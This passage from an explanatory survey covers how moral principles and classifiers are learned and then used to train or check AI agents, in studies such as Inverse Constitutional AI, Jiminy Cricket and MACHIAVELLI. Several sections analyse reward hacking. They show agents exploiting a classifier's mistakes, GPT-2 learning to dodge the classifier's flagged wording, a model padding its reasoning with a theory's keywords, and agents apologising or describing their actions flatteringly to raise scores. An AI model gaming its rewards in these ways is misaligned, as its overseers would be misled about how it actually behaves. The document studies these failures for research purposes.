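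Anderson and Anderson compared the program's answers with those of five ethicists on 28 questions about four kinds of dilemma. The answers matched in 123 of 140 cases (88 per cent). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112 (85 per cent). The program had also learned from 60 per cent of the questions, so the test largely measures whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts. They disagreed with those verdicts most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addresses.

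### Letting a language model propose the principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do without duties and scores. In constitutional AI, a language model gives feedback according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use the feedback to train a model. Findeis and colleagues work in the opposite direction, from people's choices between two chatbot replies to a list that would reproduce those choices:

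1. A language model reads a pair of replies, with the preferred one marked, and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar rules and keeps one from each group at random.
3. The model applies each remaining rule to the pairs, recording which reply the rule favours or that it is irrelevant.
4. The program discards rules that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. It ranks the others by their correct choices minus their incorrect ones and keeps the best few, usually five.

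The list is tested by having a language model use it to choose between replies. Choices between chatbot replies are not moral verdicts, and many of the rules concern length or format. But the same procedure could work on pairs of actions, such as those in a *Goofus and Gallant* strip, where the better action is already marked.

The researchers used two OpenAI models that are now old. The table shows how often each model's choices matched the data.

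| Choices to reproduce | Model | No principles | Inferred principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Human choices (AlpacaEval) | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same human choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The method recovered simple rules from the invented preferences, although the researchers tested it on the same 30 pairs it had learned from. GPT-4o did slightly worse on the human choices with the principles than without them. It already shared most of the annotators' preferences, so a good score on such data is weak evidence that the principles are right.

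Reversing the choices in the data is a better test, because the model's own preferences then give the wrong answers. Principles that the researchers had tested and filtered raised the model's agreement with the reversed choices from 26.9 to 66.4 per cent, while a random selection of candidate principles gave 40.8 per cent. Even the filtered principles did worse than reversing GPT-4o's own choices, which would have matched 72.3 per cent.

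In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with six models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and three collections of human choices. Lists of 30 principles reproduced 64.5 per cent of the choices kept aside for testing, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the models rewrote weak principles after seeing examples where those principles succeeded and failed, the figure rose to 65.5 per cent, a gain within the margin of error.

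They also point out that a list of principles does not specify what to do when the principles conflict, so the answer depends on how someone applies the list. The Andersons' rules largely avoid this problem. With the original principles, a language model and a simple majority vote among the principles gave the same answer for only 73.4 per cent of the pairs. Models also interpret the principles differently. When two models both treated a principle as relevant, they agreed 72.2 per cent of the time on which reply it favoured. A single model gave the same answer 80.5 per cent of the time when the researchers repeated the question.

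### Five verdicts, two principles

The main objection to both methods is underdetermination, meaning that different principles can fit the same verdicts. In the medical dilemma, for example, MedEthEx learned what might be called the any-harm rule, under which any preventable harm is enough to justify trying again. Under an alternative, the total rule, the health worker adds the differences for harm and good and tries again if the total is at least 4. Both rules accept every fully autonomous refusal.

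The first four cases in this table are the ones MedEthEx learned from. The last two are invented, and in both the patient refuses because of a false rumour.

| Refused treatment | Harm | Good | Verdict | Any-harm rule | Total rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (fully autonomous) | 4 | 4 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Medicine for symptoms | 0 | 2 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Chemotherapy | 2 | 2 | Try again | Try again | Try again |
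| Surgery | 0 | 4 | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Tetanus injection | 4 | 0 | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Cream to prevent a mild infection | 2 | 0 | ? | Try again | Accept |

The difference matters because Anderson and colleagues take their result to support Ross's view that avoiding harm carries more weight than doing good. The total rule gives the two duties equal weight and fits all four of their training verdicts, so those verdicts cannot support his view. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other rules could cover the same cases.

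The same thing happens with Inverse Constitutional AI. Clifford and colleagues ran it with two models on PRISM, a collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. DeepSeek v3.1's list included rules about understanding the user's concern and considering relationships, while GPT-4o mini's included rules about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice. The lists reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the test choices, respectively. Each model applied its own list, so its own preferences may account for some of the match, but the scores don't show which list better explains people's choices. Findeis and colleagues accept that several lists may fit equally well and that they cannot show that annotators used any of them.

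### Choosing between principles that fit

One reply is to collect more verdicts on cases where the candidate principles disagree. An ethicist's verdict on the cream would rule out either the any-harm rule or the total rule. The medical dilemma needs few verdicts if we assume that satisfying one duty better, with the others unchanged, never makes an action worse. The four training verdicts then settle 12 of the remaining 14 cases, all except the two invented ones. A particularist such as Dancy would reject this assumption, however, because particularists hold that a duty can count for an action in one case and against it in another.

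More duties make the task much harder. The driving dilemma has five, and their scores allow 18,225 combinations of differences, although many could never occur. Under the rule that GenEth learned from six cases, an action is preferable if it is better at either keeping to the lane or preventing harm. If leaving the lane is the only way to avoid a pedestrian, the rule therefore ranks swerving above staying in lane and also the reverse. Adding this case would correct the rule. GenEth can suggest what type of case to add, but somebody has to think of the case itself.

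Nobody can list every possible story or chatbot conversation, and some principles nearly always lead to the same verdict. In a children's comic, most lies probably also break an adult's rule, so the verdicts may not show whether honesty or obedience matters. To separate the two, someone would have to write a case in which an adult tells a child to lie.

Experts can also review the principles and reject those that are plainly bad reasons. Findeis and colleagues tested a rule that selects the reply that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It applied to 96.9 per cent of the PRISM pairs they examined and matched people's choices in 57.7 per cent of those. Few developers would want it as a principle, but if an expert removes it, the list reflects the expert's judgement as well as the annotators'. Experts who only give verdicts, as in the GenEth test, cannot distinguish between two principles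 that lead to the same answer on every question.

A preference for simple rules helps prevent a program from memorising its cases. MedEthEx favours rules that restrict as few duties as possible, and Findeis and colleagues limit both the length and the number of their principles. But how simple a rule is depends on how one writes it. MedEthEx can only set a minimum for each duty, so the any-harm rule for trying again needs two alternatives (harm ≥ 1, or good ≥ 3). The total rule needs three: harm ≥ 3, good ≥ 3, or both ≥ 1. If the program could add scores, the total rule would need only one condition, harm + good ≥ 4, and would be the simpler of the two.

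Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, return to asking annotators for reasons. In one example, a user writes nonsense words, and an annotator prefers the longer of two replies asking for clarification, writing that the shorter one seemed dismissive. From the choice alone, a model might infer a preference for detail. Bell and colleagues turn such reasons into principles, then add more principles from a survey about how AI should behave in general.

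Of 51 people who compared the resulting list with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 personally preferred the new list. The survey principles may explain much of this preference. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and each of these themes was at least four times as common in the survey as in the annotators' reasons. Using stated reasons also brings back the problem that people may not know why they reached a verdict.

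### What people still have to supply

MedEthEx and GenEth learn how duties combine, but an ethicist supplies the duties, the scores and the verdicts. The scores already contain much of the moral judgement. In the surgery case, for example, the ethicist must decide before the program starts whether a depressed patient's refusal is fully autonomous, which is a difficult question.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) applies inductive logic programming to customer service. Its rule for "unethical" replies can include only three conditions, which the researchers chose: making a claim without evidence, spreading a false belief and exploiting emotions. A reply that merely insults the customer meets none of them, so the program could not learn why such a reply is wrong.

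Inverse Constitutional AI needs no scores, but its list can contain only principles that the language model proposes. The researchers' instructions influence these proposals by suggesting that the model look for differences in "content, subjects, traits, writing style or topic". The instructions do not mention morality, so a developer who wanted moral principles would have to change them.

The model's own biases would still affect the result. A model that neglects promise-keeping, as those tested by Machidon and colleagues did, may never propose "keep your promises". If it doesn't, the later steps cannot add that principle, however well it fits the verdicts.

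## Using a classifier to train an agent

Researchers who train agents with moral classifiers have mostly used verdicts and ignored principles, because the usual training method, reinforcement learning, needs only a number. The agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on what it did. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Many methods also estimate each action's Q-value, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that earns a point for every form it stamps, walking towards a form would have a higher Q-value than walking away from it.

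An agent that learns only from such points has no incentive to be polite to anyone it meets on the way. A classifier can influence the agent through reward shaping, which changes the reward it learns from, or through policy shaping, which changes its preferences among actions without changing the reward.

### Three rules for combining task and verdict

In their 2021 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues tried both methods with the *Goofus and Gallant* classifier. Their agents played short text-based games that list the available actions at each step. A network called the actor gives each action a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A second network, the critic, estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The classifier takes a description of the action as input and outputs two logits, here called A (acceptable) and U (unacceptable).

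- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by A.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by A − U.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and multiplies the actor's logit for each action by A − U.

The next table applies the rules to a kind act (A = 2, U = −0.5) and an unkind act (A = 0.5, U = 2). All the numbers are invented.

| Rule and starting value | Kind act | Unkind act |
|---|---|---|
| GG-pos, task reward 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
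| GG-mix, task reward 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| GG-shaped, actor's logit 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| GG-pos or GG-mix, task reward 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GG-mix, task reward −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| GG-shaped, actor's logit −1 | −2.5 | 1.5 |

The first three rows show the intended effect, although GG-pos still rewards the agent for the unkind act. The other three show problems that follow from the formulas as printed. Because both reward rules multiply by the task reward, neither encourages a helpful act whose task reward is zero. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so an unkind act with a negative task reward can earn more reward for being unkind.

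The paper describes no negative task rewards in its games, but negative logits are common, and their sign has no significance on its own because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the kind and unkind acts have equal logits, the agent is equally likely to choose either. GG-shaped raises the kind act's probability to 98 per cent if both logits are 1, but raises the unkind act's probability to 98 per cent if both are −1. The actor may learn to keep its logits positive during training, but the rule does not require it to. Adding A − U to the logit instead of multiplying by it would avoid the problem.

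### Playground, Superhero and Clerk

Al Nahian and colleagues built three small worlds, each with a different conflict between the task and good behaviour. They trained each kind of agent five times per world and compared it with a baseline agent that learned from the task reward alone.

In Playground World, the agent is a child who must put on sports gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or tease its teammates, but it does not have to. In Superhero World, it must find out about a bank robbery and stop it. The quick way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers, and the slower way is to ask questions and persuade the robbers to surrender. In Clerk World, it works in a post office, where it finds and stamps forms. Whenever it helps or consults somebody, a random form stops earning points.

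In Playground and Superhero, every agent eventually earned the maximum task reward, so the classifier did not reduce the final score. In Superhero, the baseline agent favoured the violent shortcut, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route. GG-shaped took it more often than not, but less consistently.

The order reversed in Clerk World. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, while GG-shaped helped far more often but earned only about 40 per cent of the highest task score observed. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the normative reward was too small to make up for the points lost by helping. However, their formulas calculate the normative reward by multiplying the task reward. Helping earns no task reward, so it brings no normative reward either, and only GG-shaped could make it more likely.

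Helping others may not fully explain GG-shaped's low score. The classifier scored helping and stamping about the same, but its scores for walking in any direction leaned towards "unacceptable". The forms are scattered around the post office, so an agent discouraged from walking will find fewer of them. The researchers also note that the agent's score fell later in training without any increase in normative actions, which suggests that something besides helpfulness was lowering it.

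The results also depend on what they count as a normative action. For Playground and Clerk, they first listed the task actions, the smallest set needed to complete the quest. They then counted every other available action as normative unless it made the quest fail. As printed, this definition includes waiting, looking around and even annoying one's teammates. About 40 per cent of the actions GG-pos and GG-shaped took in Playground were "normative", but this shows only that the agents did more things unrelated to the task, not that they treated anyone better.

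The classifier scored annoying a teammate almost as highly as helping one, so it could hardly have taught the agents the difference. It is also odd that GG-pos took these actions so often, since they earn no task reward and its rule therefore cannot encourage them. Small values of A may have shrunk all the rewards, so the agent had less to gain from finishing quickly.

For Superhero, the researchers compared normative actions with non-normative ones, which gives better evidence of how the agents behaved. Yet the classifier's average scores do not obviously explain the result. "Shoot robbers" averaged 0.324 for acceptable and 0.289 for unacceptable, while persuading them to surrender averaged 0.309 and 0.294. Under either reward rule, scores like these would give shooting a slightly higher reward. But the agents learned from the raw logits for individual descriptions, which may have ranked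 the two actions differently.

### The same actions in different words

Whenever an agent acted, the game normally picked randomly from the crowd workers' three descriptions of the action. To test how much the wording mattered, Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix separately on each set of descriptions and kept everything else the same.

In Superhero World, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets. With the third, it mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier judged some descriptions the opposite way from the researchers. The robbery, the available actions and the points were identical for all three sets, so changing the phrasing alone changed what the agent learned to do.

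The classifier's highest "unacceptable" score for any description of an action shows how erratic it could be.

| Action | Highest "unacceptable" score |
|---|---|
| Go north | 0.471 |
| Look | 0.424 |
| Beat informant | 0.321 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.310 |
| Make fun of others | 0.216 |

The classifier therefore rated at least one description of looking around the room as worse than every description of shooting someone. The researchers had crowd workers write the descriptions so that the researchers' own phrasing would not bias the results. This is sensible for an experiment, but an agent outside a game would need another source of descriptions. If it wrote its own, training could reward it for describing its actions in a flattering way.

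### A conscience for adventure games

The three worlds have only 12 locations between them. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s, with 1,838 locations in total. Skilled annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally relevant events. They graded each harm from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. An agent's "immorality" is the sum of the grades for the harm it does to others in one episode.

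The labels follow Ross's idea that an act can be bad in one respect even if something else outweighs it. They also show that a game's points can be a poor moral guide, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs written by experts were immoral.

The agent, called CALM, uses a language model to propose actions and Q-values to choose among them. Hendrycks and colleagues added a classifier trained on the everyday verdicts in the ETHICS dataset. It reads the proposed action as a short sentence beginning with "I" and outputs a score for how immoral the action is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent's Q-value for that action falls by 10:

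Q′ = Q − 10 if the immorality score is above the threshold; otherwise Q′ = Q

Suppose that stealing a lantern has a Q-value of 4 and asking for it has a Q-value of 3. If the classifier flags the theft, a penalty of 10 effectively bans it by lowering its Q-value to −6, and the agent asks instead.

The researchers compared this rule with several alternatives. One used an oracle, which gave the agent the annotators' true labels instead of the classifier's output.

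| Agent | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| CALM alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, Q-value penalty above threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier, Q-value penalty proportional to score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier, 0.5 taken off the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Oracle, 0.5 taken off the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Oracle, Q-value penalty | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

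The classifier reduced the agent's immorality by 39 per cent, from 3.13 to 1.90, and barely reduced its progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent, probably because someone divided the fall by the final figure instead of the original. The same mistake would explain why the paper elsewhere describes a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 as a reduction of 34 per cent, when it is 26 per cent.

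The benefit was also uneven. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games (23 according to the paper's text), and two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the average fall. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by about a quarter. Neither version of the agent scored any points in *Starcross*.

The oracle shows how much better the agent could have behaved with a perfect classifier. The immorality of 0.13 that remains with the oracle comes from harm that the underlying agent could not avoid. The trained classifier reduced immorality about two-fifths as much as the oracle did. It was right on only 63.4 per cent of a deliberately hard set of test questions, so its verdicts could have been much better.

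Using the score without a threshold worked worse, although it keeps more information. Suppose two harmless actions have scores of 0.05 and 0.20. Multiplied by 10, these become penalties of 0.5 and 2.0, and the difference of 1.5 could easily make the agent choose the less useful action. With a threshold, neither action receives a penalty, but an act just above the threshold receives the same penalty as a murder.

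Policy shaping also beat reward shaping, even with the oracle's perfect labels. Under reward shaping, an agent that loses 0.5 points for stealing can still profit if the theft earns more than that, and it has to steal before it can learn about the penalty. Policy shaping penalises the Q-value before the agent acts, so it reduced immoral actions from the start of training. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Q-value penalty is 10 and the reward penalty is 0.5. Some of the advantage may come from the penalty's size rather than its placement. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out an advantage of reward shaping, which is that it can account for an action's consequences.

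Every agent completed less than 4 per cent of the remaining game on average, so the results mostly concern agents that wander and accomplish little. The human experts caused far more harm in total because they finished the games, which sometimes requires causing harm. For each percentage point of progress, however, the experts scored 0.14 for immorality, compared with 0.52 for the agent with the classifier.

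Later researchers kept the games' approach but replaced parts of it. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) describes GALAD, a 2022 agent that used Delphi for moral guidance. *TextQuests* (2025) has large language models play text games and totals their harmful actions using the same kind of grading. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses the thresholded penalty, applied during training, as a baseline for a method that shapes an agent's choices without retraining it.

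### Training GPT-2 to write about better behaviour

A language model can be trained in a similar way if each sentence it writes is treated as an action. In 2020, Peng and colleagues did this with a small version of GPT-2 already trained to imitate one of three story collections. They gave the model a sentence from its collection, and a normative classifier labelled the sentence it wrote next. For every collection except ROCstories, the classifier had first been trained on the comic.

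An unacceptable label increased the model's loss. Peng and colleagues averaged the loss for predicting each reference word over the sentence and added a penalty proportional to the average:

total loss = average word loss × (1 + ρβ) for an unacceptable sentence

total loss = average word loss for an acceptable one

ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and β starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 with each round of training. If the average word loss is 3 and ρ is 1 (invented values), an unacceptable sentence has a loss of 6 at first and 4.5 after ten rounds. As printed, the formula only strengthens the pull towards the reference words (the paper's "ground truth") and has no term that pushes the model away from the unacceptable sentence.

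The method nevertheless worked, though how well depends on whether the classifier or crowd workers label the sentences. Peng and colleagues reported the classifier's labels and also had at least three crowd workers label each sentence.

| Unacceptable sentences | Classifier: before | Classifier: after | People: before | People: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories | 64.2% | 26.4% | 58.5% | 22.6% |
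| *Plotto* | 81.3% | 59.2% | 72.9% | 53.1% |
| Science fiction | 35.1% | 15.8% | 26.6% | 18.3% |

The improvement was about 60 per cent for ROCstories and 27 per cent for *Plotto*, whether measured by people or by the classifier. For science fiction, the count fell by 55 per cent when measured by the classifier but by only 31 per cent when measured by people.

Before training, the classifier flagged more of GPT-2's science fiction sentences than people did, and afterwards it flagged fewer than they did. The difference between the two rates shifted by 11 percentage points. Chance would rarely produce so large a shift, given about 300 sentences in each test and a classifier that disagreed with people on roughly 18 per cent of them. GPT-2 probably learned to avoid wording that the classifier tended to flag, as well as behaviour that people objected to.

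The same thing happened when the team replaced the normative classifier with one for toxic comments and started from a balanced mixture of text. The number of sentences the classifier labelled toxic fell by 35 per cent, while the number people judged toxic fell by 13 per cent. In one of the experiments on negative sentiment, however, people's judgements showed a larger improvement than the classifier's labels.

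The comparison is still useful, although GPT-2 is now outdated. If Peng and colleagues had used the classifier to score its own results, the science fiction model would have looked almost twice as successful as it was.

### Why an agent can learn the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes on a fixed test set affect only the sentences they concern, but an agent in training tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward. Suppose a classifier wrongly approves 6 per cent of unacceptable acts, and an agent has 20 unacceptable shortcuts to its goal. If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier approves at least one shortcut is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71 per cent. If it does, the agent can use that shortcut every time.

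Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter most. They analyse policy-gradient training, a family of methods that raises the probability of actions with above-average rewards. In the simplest case they consider, each action's logit changes at this rate:

rate = probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

In the following invented example, the classifier mistakenly gives teasing a high reward.

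| Action | Probability | Reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 × (1.0 − 0.58) = 0.042 |
| Tease | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.58) = 0.132 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.58) = −0.174 |

Helping has the highest reward, but the logit for teasing grows three times as fast because the agent already teases so often. If the agent initially teased with a probability of only 0.001 and waited the rest of the time, the logit for teasing would grow less than 1 per cent as fast as the logit for helping. The same classifier mistake would then do little harm, at least early in training.

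Shang and colleagues divide errors in the reward into three kinds. An error is harmful if it draws the agent towards bad actions or slows its progress towards good ones. It is usually benign if the agent is very unlikely to take the action, or if the mistaken reward is still below average. It can be beneficial if it gives a low reward to a mediocre action that would otherwise hold the agent back. Their proofs concern a simplified policy that faces a single situation. In experiments with real language models, measures that weighted errors by their harmfulness typically predicted the results of training better than plain accuracy did, but their predictions were often still weak.

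Test accuracy alone is not a good basis for choosing a classifier to train an agent. The dangerous errors are about actions the agent already takes often, and a test set of comic panels contains few of those.

Whether an error in a score matters depends on how the score is used. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the highest-scoring output still chooses the best one. But GG-mix multiplies the task reward by A − U, so adding a constant to A − U can turn a penalty into a reward.

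*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that as training continues, the score typically keeps rising while the actual quality levels off and then declines. Retraining the scoring model on new human feedback slows this process, but each round helps less than the one before.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a scoring model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which misled the model trained on it. A classifier trained on the behaviour of Gallant, the boy who says sorry in the children's comic, might well approve of almost any sentence containing an apology. An agent could then learn to apologise without changing the rest of its behaviour.

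Rewarding good behaviour carries a further risk even if every verdict is correct. Suppose the designers of Clerk World fixed the multiplication by zero by adding a bonus for each helpful act. The clerk might then keep helping the same customer and never stamp a form. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a similar problem with rules such as how to drive when pedestrians are present. An agent complies with such a rule whenever there are no pedestrians, so a bonus for compliance rewards it for lingering on empty roads. The researchers punish violations instead. This stops the lingering, but it gives an agent no reason to do kind things that the rules do not require.

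### Moral rewards for language-model agents

Recent work applies these ideas to language models that choose actions, often with an explicit formula or a list of labels in place of a trained classifier. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

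The researchers compared three main rewards. The selfish reward is the agent's own points, and the utilitarian reward is the two players' combined points. The deontological reward, which follows a rule regardless of the outcome, subtracts 3 whenever the agent defects against someone who cooperated in the previous round.

Against an opponent that copied the agent's last move, the selfish agent learned to defect, the utilitarian agent learned to cooperate, and the deontological agent learned to follow its rule nearly all the time. Moral rewards could also undo selfish training. Agents trained for 500 episodes on the selfish reward and then 500 on a moral one later played much like agents trained on the moral reward throughout.

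The utilitarian agent went on cooperating in a different game where defecting would have given the players a higher total, even though its training involved no classifier whose mistaken verdicts it could exploit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating raises the total by 2 points whatever the other player does, so "cooperate" and "maximise the total" earn the same rewards in training, just as different principles can fit the same verdicts. The deontological rule transferred better to the other games, perhaps because it refers only to the other player's last move and not to the payoffs.

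The choice of training game also seems to matter. *Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated environments. The reduction occurred only with games in which a group contributes to a shared good, not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the game's complexity suited the model's ability.

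In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) took 680 contested written dilemmas from MoralChoice and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which of two actions a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory, using 119 scenarios on which the theories disagreed for training and 50 others for testing.

The model earned 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2. An and Du chose the cap so that vocabulary could not outweigh the decision. A wrong choice earns at most −1 + 2 = 1 point, which is less than the 3 points for a right choice with no keywords.

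The cap does not remove the incentive entirely. The training method compares four answers to the same scenario and favours those that score above the group's average. If all four make the wrong choice, their scores differ only because of keywords, so the model learns to use the theory's vocabulary while still making the wrong decision.

| Theory used for training | Alignment score before | Best score during training |
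|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

An and Du compute these scores by passing the model's agreement with the three theories through softmax, so the scores are not shares of correct decisions, and softmax can exaggerate the differences between them. With standard softmax, even a model that always agreed with one theory and never with the others would score only 0.576, so An and Du must have used a setting that widens the range of scores. They also chose each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test scenarios, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new scenarios.

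Still, the utilitarian training clearly changed the model's decisions on dilemmas it had not seen. The deontological score peaked at step 75 of 150 and then fell, which An and Du attribute to possible overfitting or instability. The virtue ethics score never rose above its starting point. An and Du suggest that the base model already leaned towards virtue ethics, although a score of 0.586 left plenty of room to improve.

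All these rewards score an agent's behaviour without identifying which principle it broke. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes adding a "moral judge", which can be a person, a group or a set of rules. When the agent violates an obligation, the judge identifies the obligation the agent should have followed, and the agent's reasoning module applies that correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. A principle classifier trained on the comic could not yet serve as the judge, because somebody would still have to set its compliance flag.

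## Checking an agent's actions as it runs

Designers who build moral feedback into an agent's training must retrain the agent whenever they change their minds about what it should avoid. They can instead leave the trained agent unchanged and adjust or check each action just before it happens. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, by a team at the software company Kitware, does this with attribute classifiers. Each classifier detects one kind of violation, so a designer can reduce killing, for example, without deciding how the agent should treat white lies.

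### Labels for half a million scenes

The classifiers and agents use MACHIAVELLI, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, which contain 572,322 annotated scenes according to *BELLS* (2024), a framework for testing AI safeguards. Each scene has several paragraphs of text, and the agent picks its next action from a menu. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for reward achieved the most but also behaved the worst.

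The labels cover thirteen kinds of violation: deception, killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, intending harm, manipulation, breaking promises, stealing, trespassing, spying, vandalism, unfairness and "other". Each is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the player kill another character?" Some overlap by design, so a killing also counts as physical harm. "Intending harm" applies only if the harm has not yet happened. Unlike with the comic's principle labels, the answer to every question can be "no", so an action like going south need not receive any label.

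Pan and colleagues automated the labelling with language models, which they found more accurate than human annotators. The Kitware team describes the labels it used as a gold standard that combines several experts' annotations. It also trained the classifiers without the records on which crowd workers had not reached a consensus.

Labels for games like these can look different to people who know the story. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) checked the labels of the Jiminy Cricket adventure games, which annotators had assigned by working from the source code. They showed crowd workers 210 labelled moments, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. The workers saw a moral issue in 81 per cent of the moments. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but they agreed with the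 full label, which also covers severity and who was affected, only 24 per cent of the time. MACHIAVELLI's labels also apply to single scenes, so even an agent with a perfect score might do things that a reader of the whole story would object to.

Researchers evaluate an action in MACHIAVELLI by the labels of the scene it leads to, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) explains. The action itself has no label, so "Open the door" counts as killing if the player's character shoots somebody in the next scene. A classifier that reads only the current scene and the proposed action has to predict what will happen, so some of its mistakes may be unavoidable.

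### Mixing two sets of preferences

The Kitware team fine-tuned a copy of ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT that can read longer texts, for each attribute. The classifier reads the scene and one of the available actions, and outputs a logit that is higher the more likely the violation is. To discourage the violation, the program reverses the sign of each logit and applies softmax across the menu, so the least suspicious action gets the highest probability. It also applies softmax to the agent's Q-values. The final probability of each action is a weighted average of the two:

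π(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent) + α × P(classifier)

At α = 0 the agent decides alone, and at α = 1 the classifier does.

In this invented example, a guard blocks a gate and the designer wants to reduce killing.

| Action | Agent's probability | Logit for killing | Classifier's probability | Mixed, α = 0.5 | Mixed, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stab the guard | 0.70 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
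| Lie to the guard | 0.20 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Turn back | 0.10 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

For stabbing, the calculation at α = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.35. At α = 0.8 it is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.14.

Mixing makes an action less likely but does not rule it out. Whatever the classifier outputs, the probability of stabbing cannot fall below (1 − α) × 0.70. A large penalty on the Q-value, like the one in the Jiminy Cricket experiments, comes much closer to ruling the action out.

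The classifier in the example also favours turning back over lying by nearly three to one, although neither action kills anyone. Softmax turns every difference between logits into a preference, including meaningless ones. In a scene where no action leads to a killing, an agent with α = 1 therefore chooses more or less arbitrarily, without regard to winning the game.

Targeting many attributes at once would weaken each of them, because the method averages the classifiers' probabilities. Suppose that ten classifiers judge the guard scene, and that only the one for killing distinguishes between the three actions. Even at α = 1, the agent would stab the guard 30 per cent of the time:

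0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.30

The main experiments avoid this by targeting one attribute at a time.

### Why most of the alarms are false

On games kept out of training, the classifiers had an average accuracy of 88.8 per cent, an average recall of 89.6 per cent and an average F1 of only 24.4 per cent. When recall is high and F1 is low, precision must be low. The paper does not list precision, but rearranging the formula for F1 gives it:

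precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)

Killing: 0.203 × 0.942 / (1.884 − 0.203) = 0.114

Fairness: 0.026 × 0.667 / (1.334 − 0.026) = 0.013

About 11 per cent of the alarms about killing are correct, compared with 1.3 per cent of those about unfairness. For the best classifier, which detects physical harm, the figure is 45 per cent.

The classifier's precision is low mainly because violations are rare. The scores for killing imply that about 1 per cent of the test actions lead to a killing. In 10,000 actions, there would be 100 killings, and the classifier would catch 94 of them. It would also flag 7.4 per cent of the harmless actions, which adds about 730 false alarms. If half of the actions led to a killing, its precision would be 93 per cent.

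The classifier's accuracy of 92.5 per cent for killing hides the problem, but it is lower than the 99 per cent that always predicting the more common label would achieve. The team trained each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which helps it recognise rare violations but also makes it predict them far too often.

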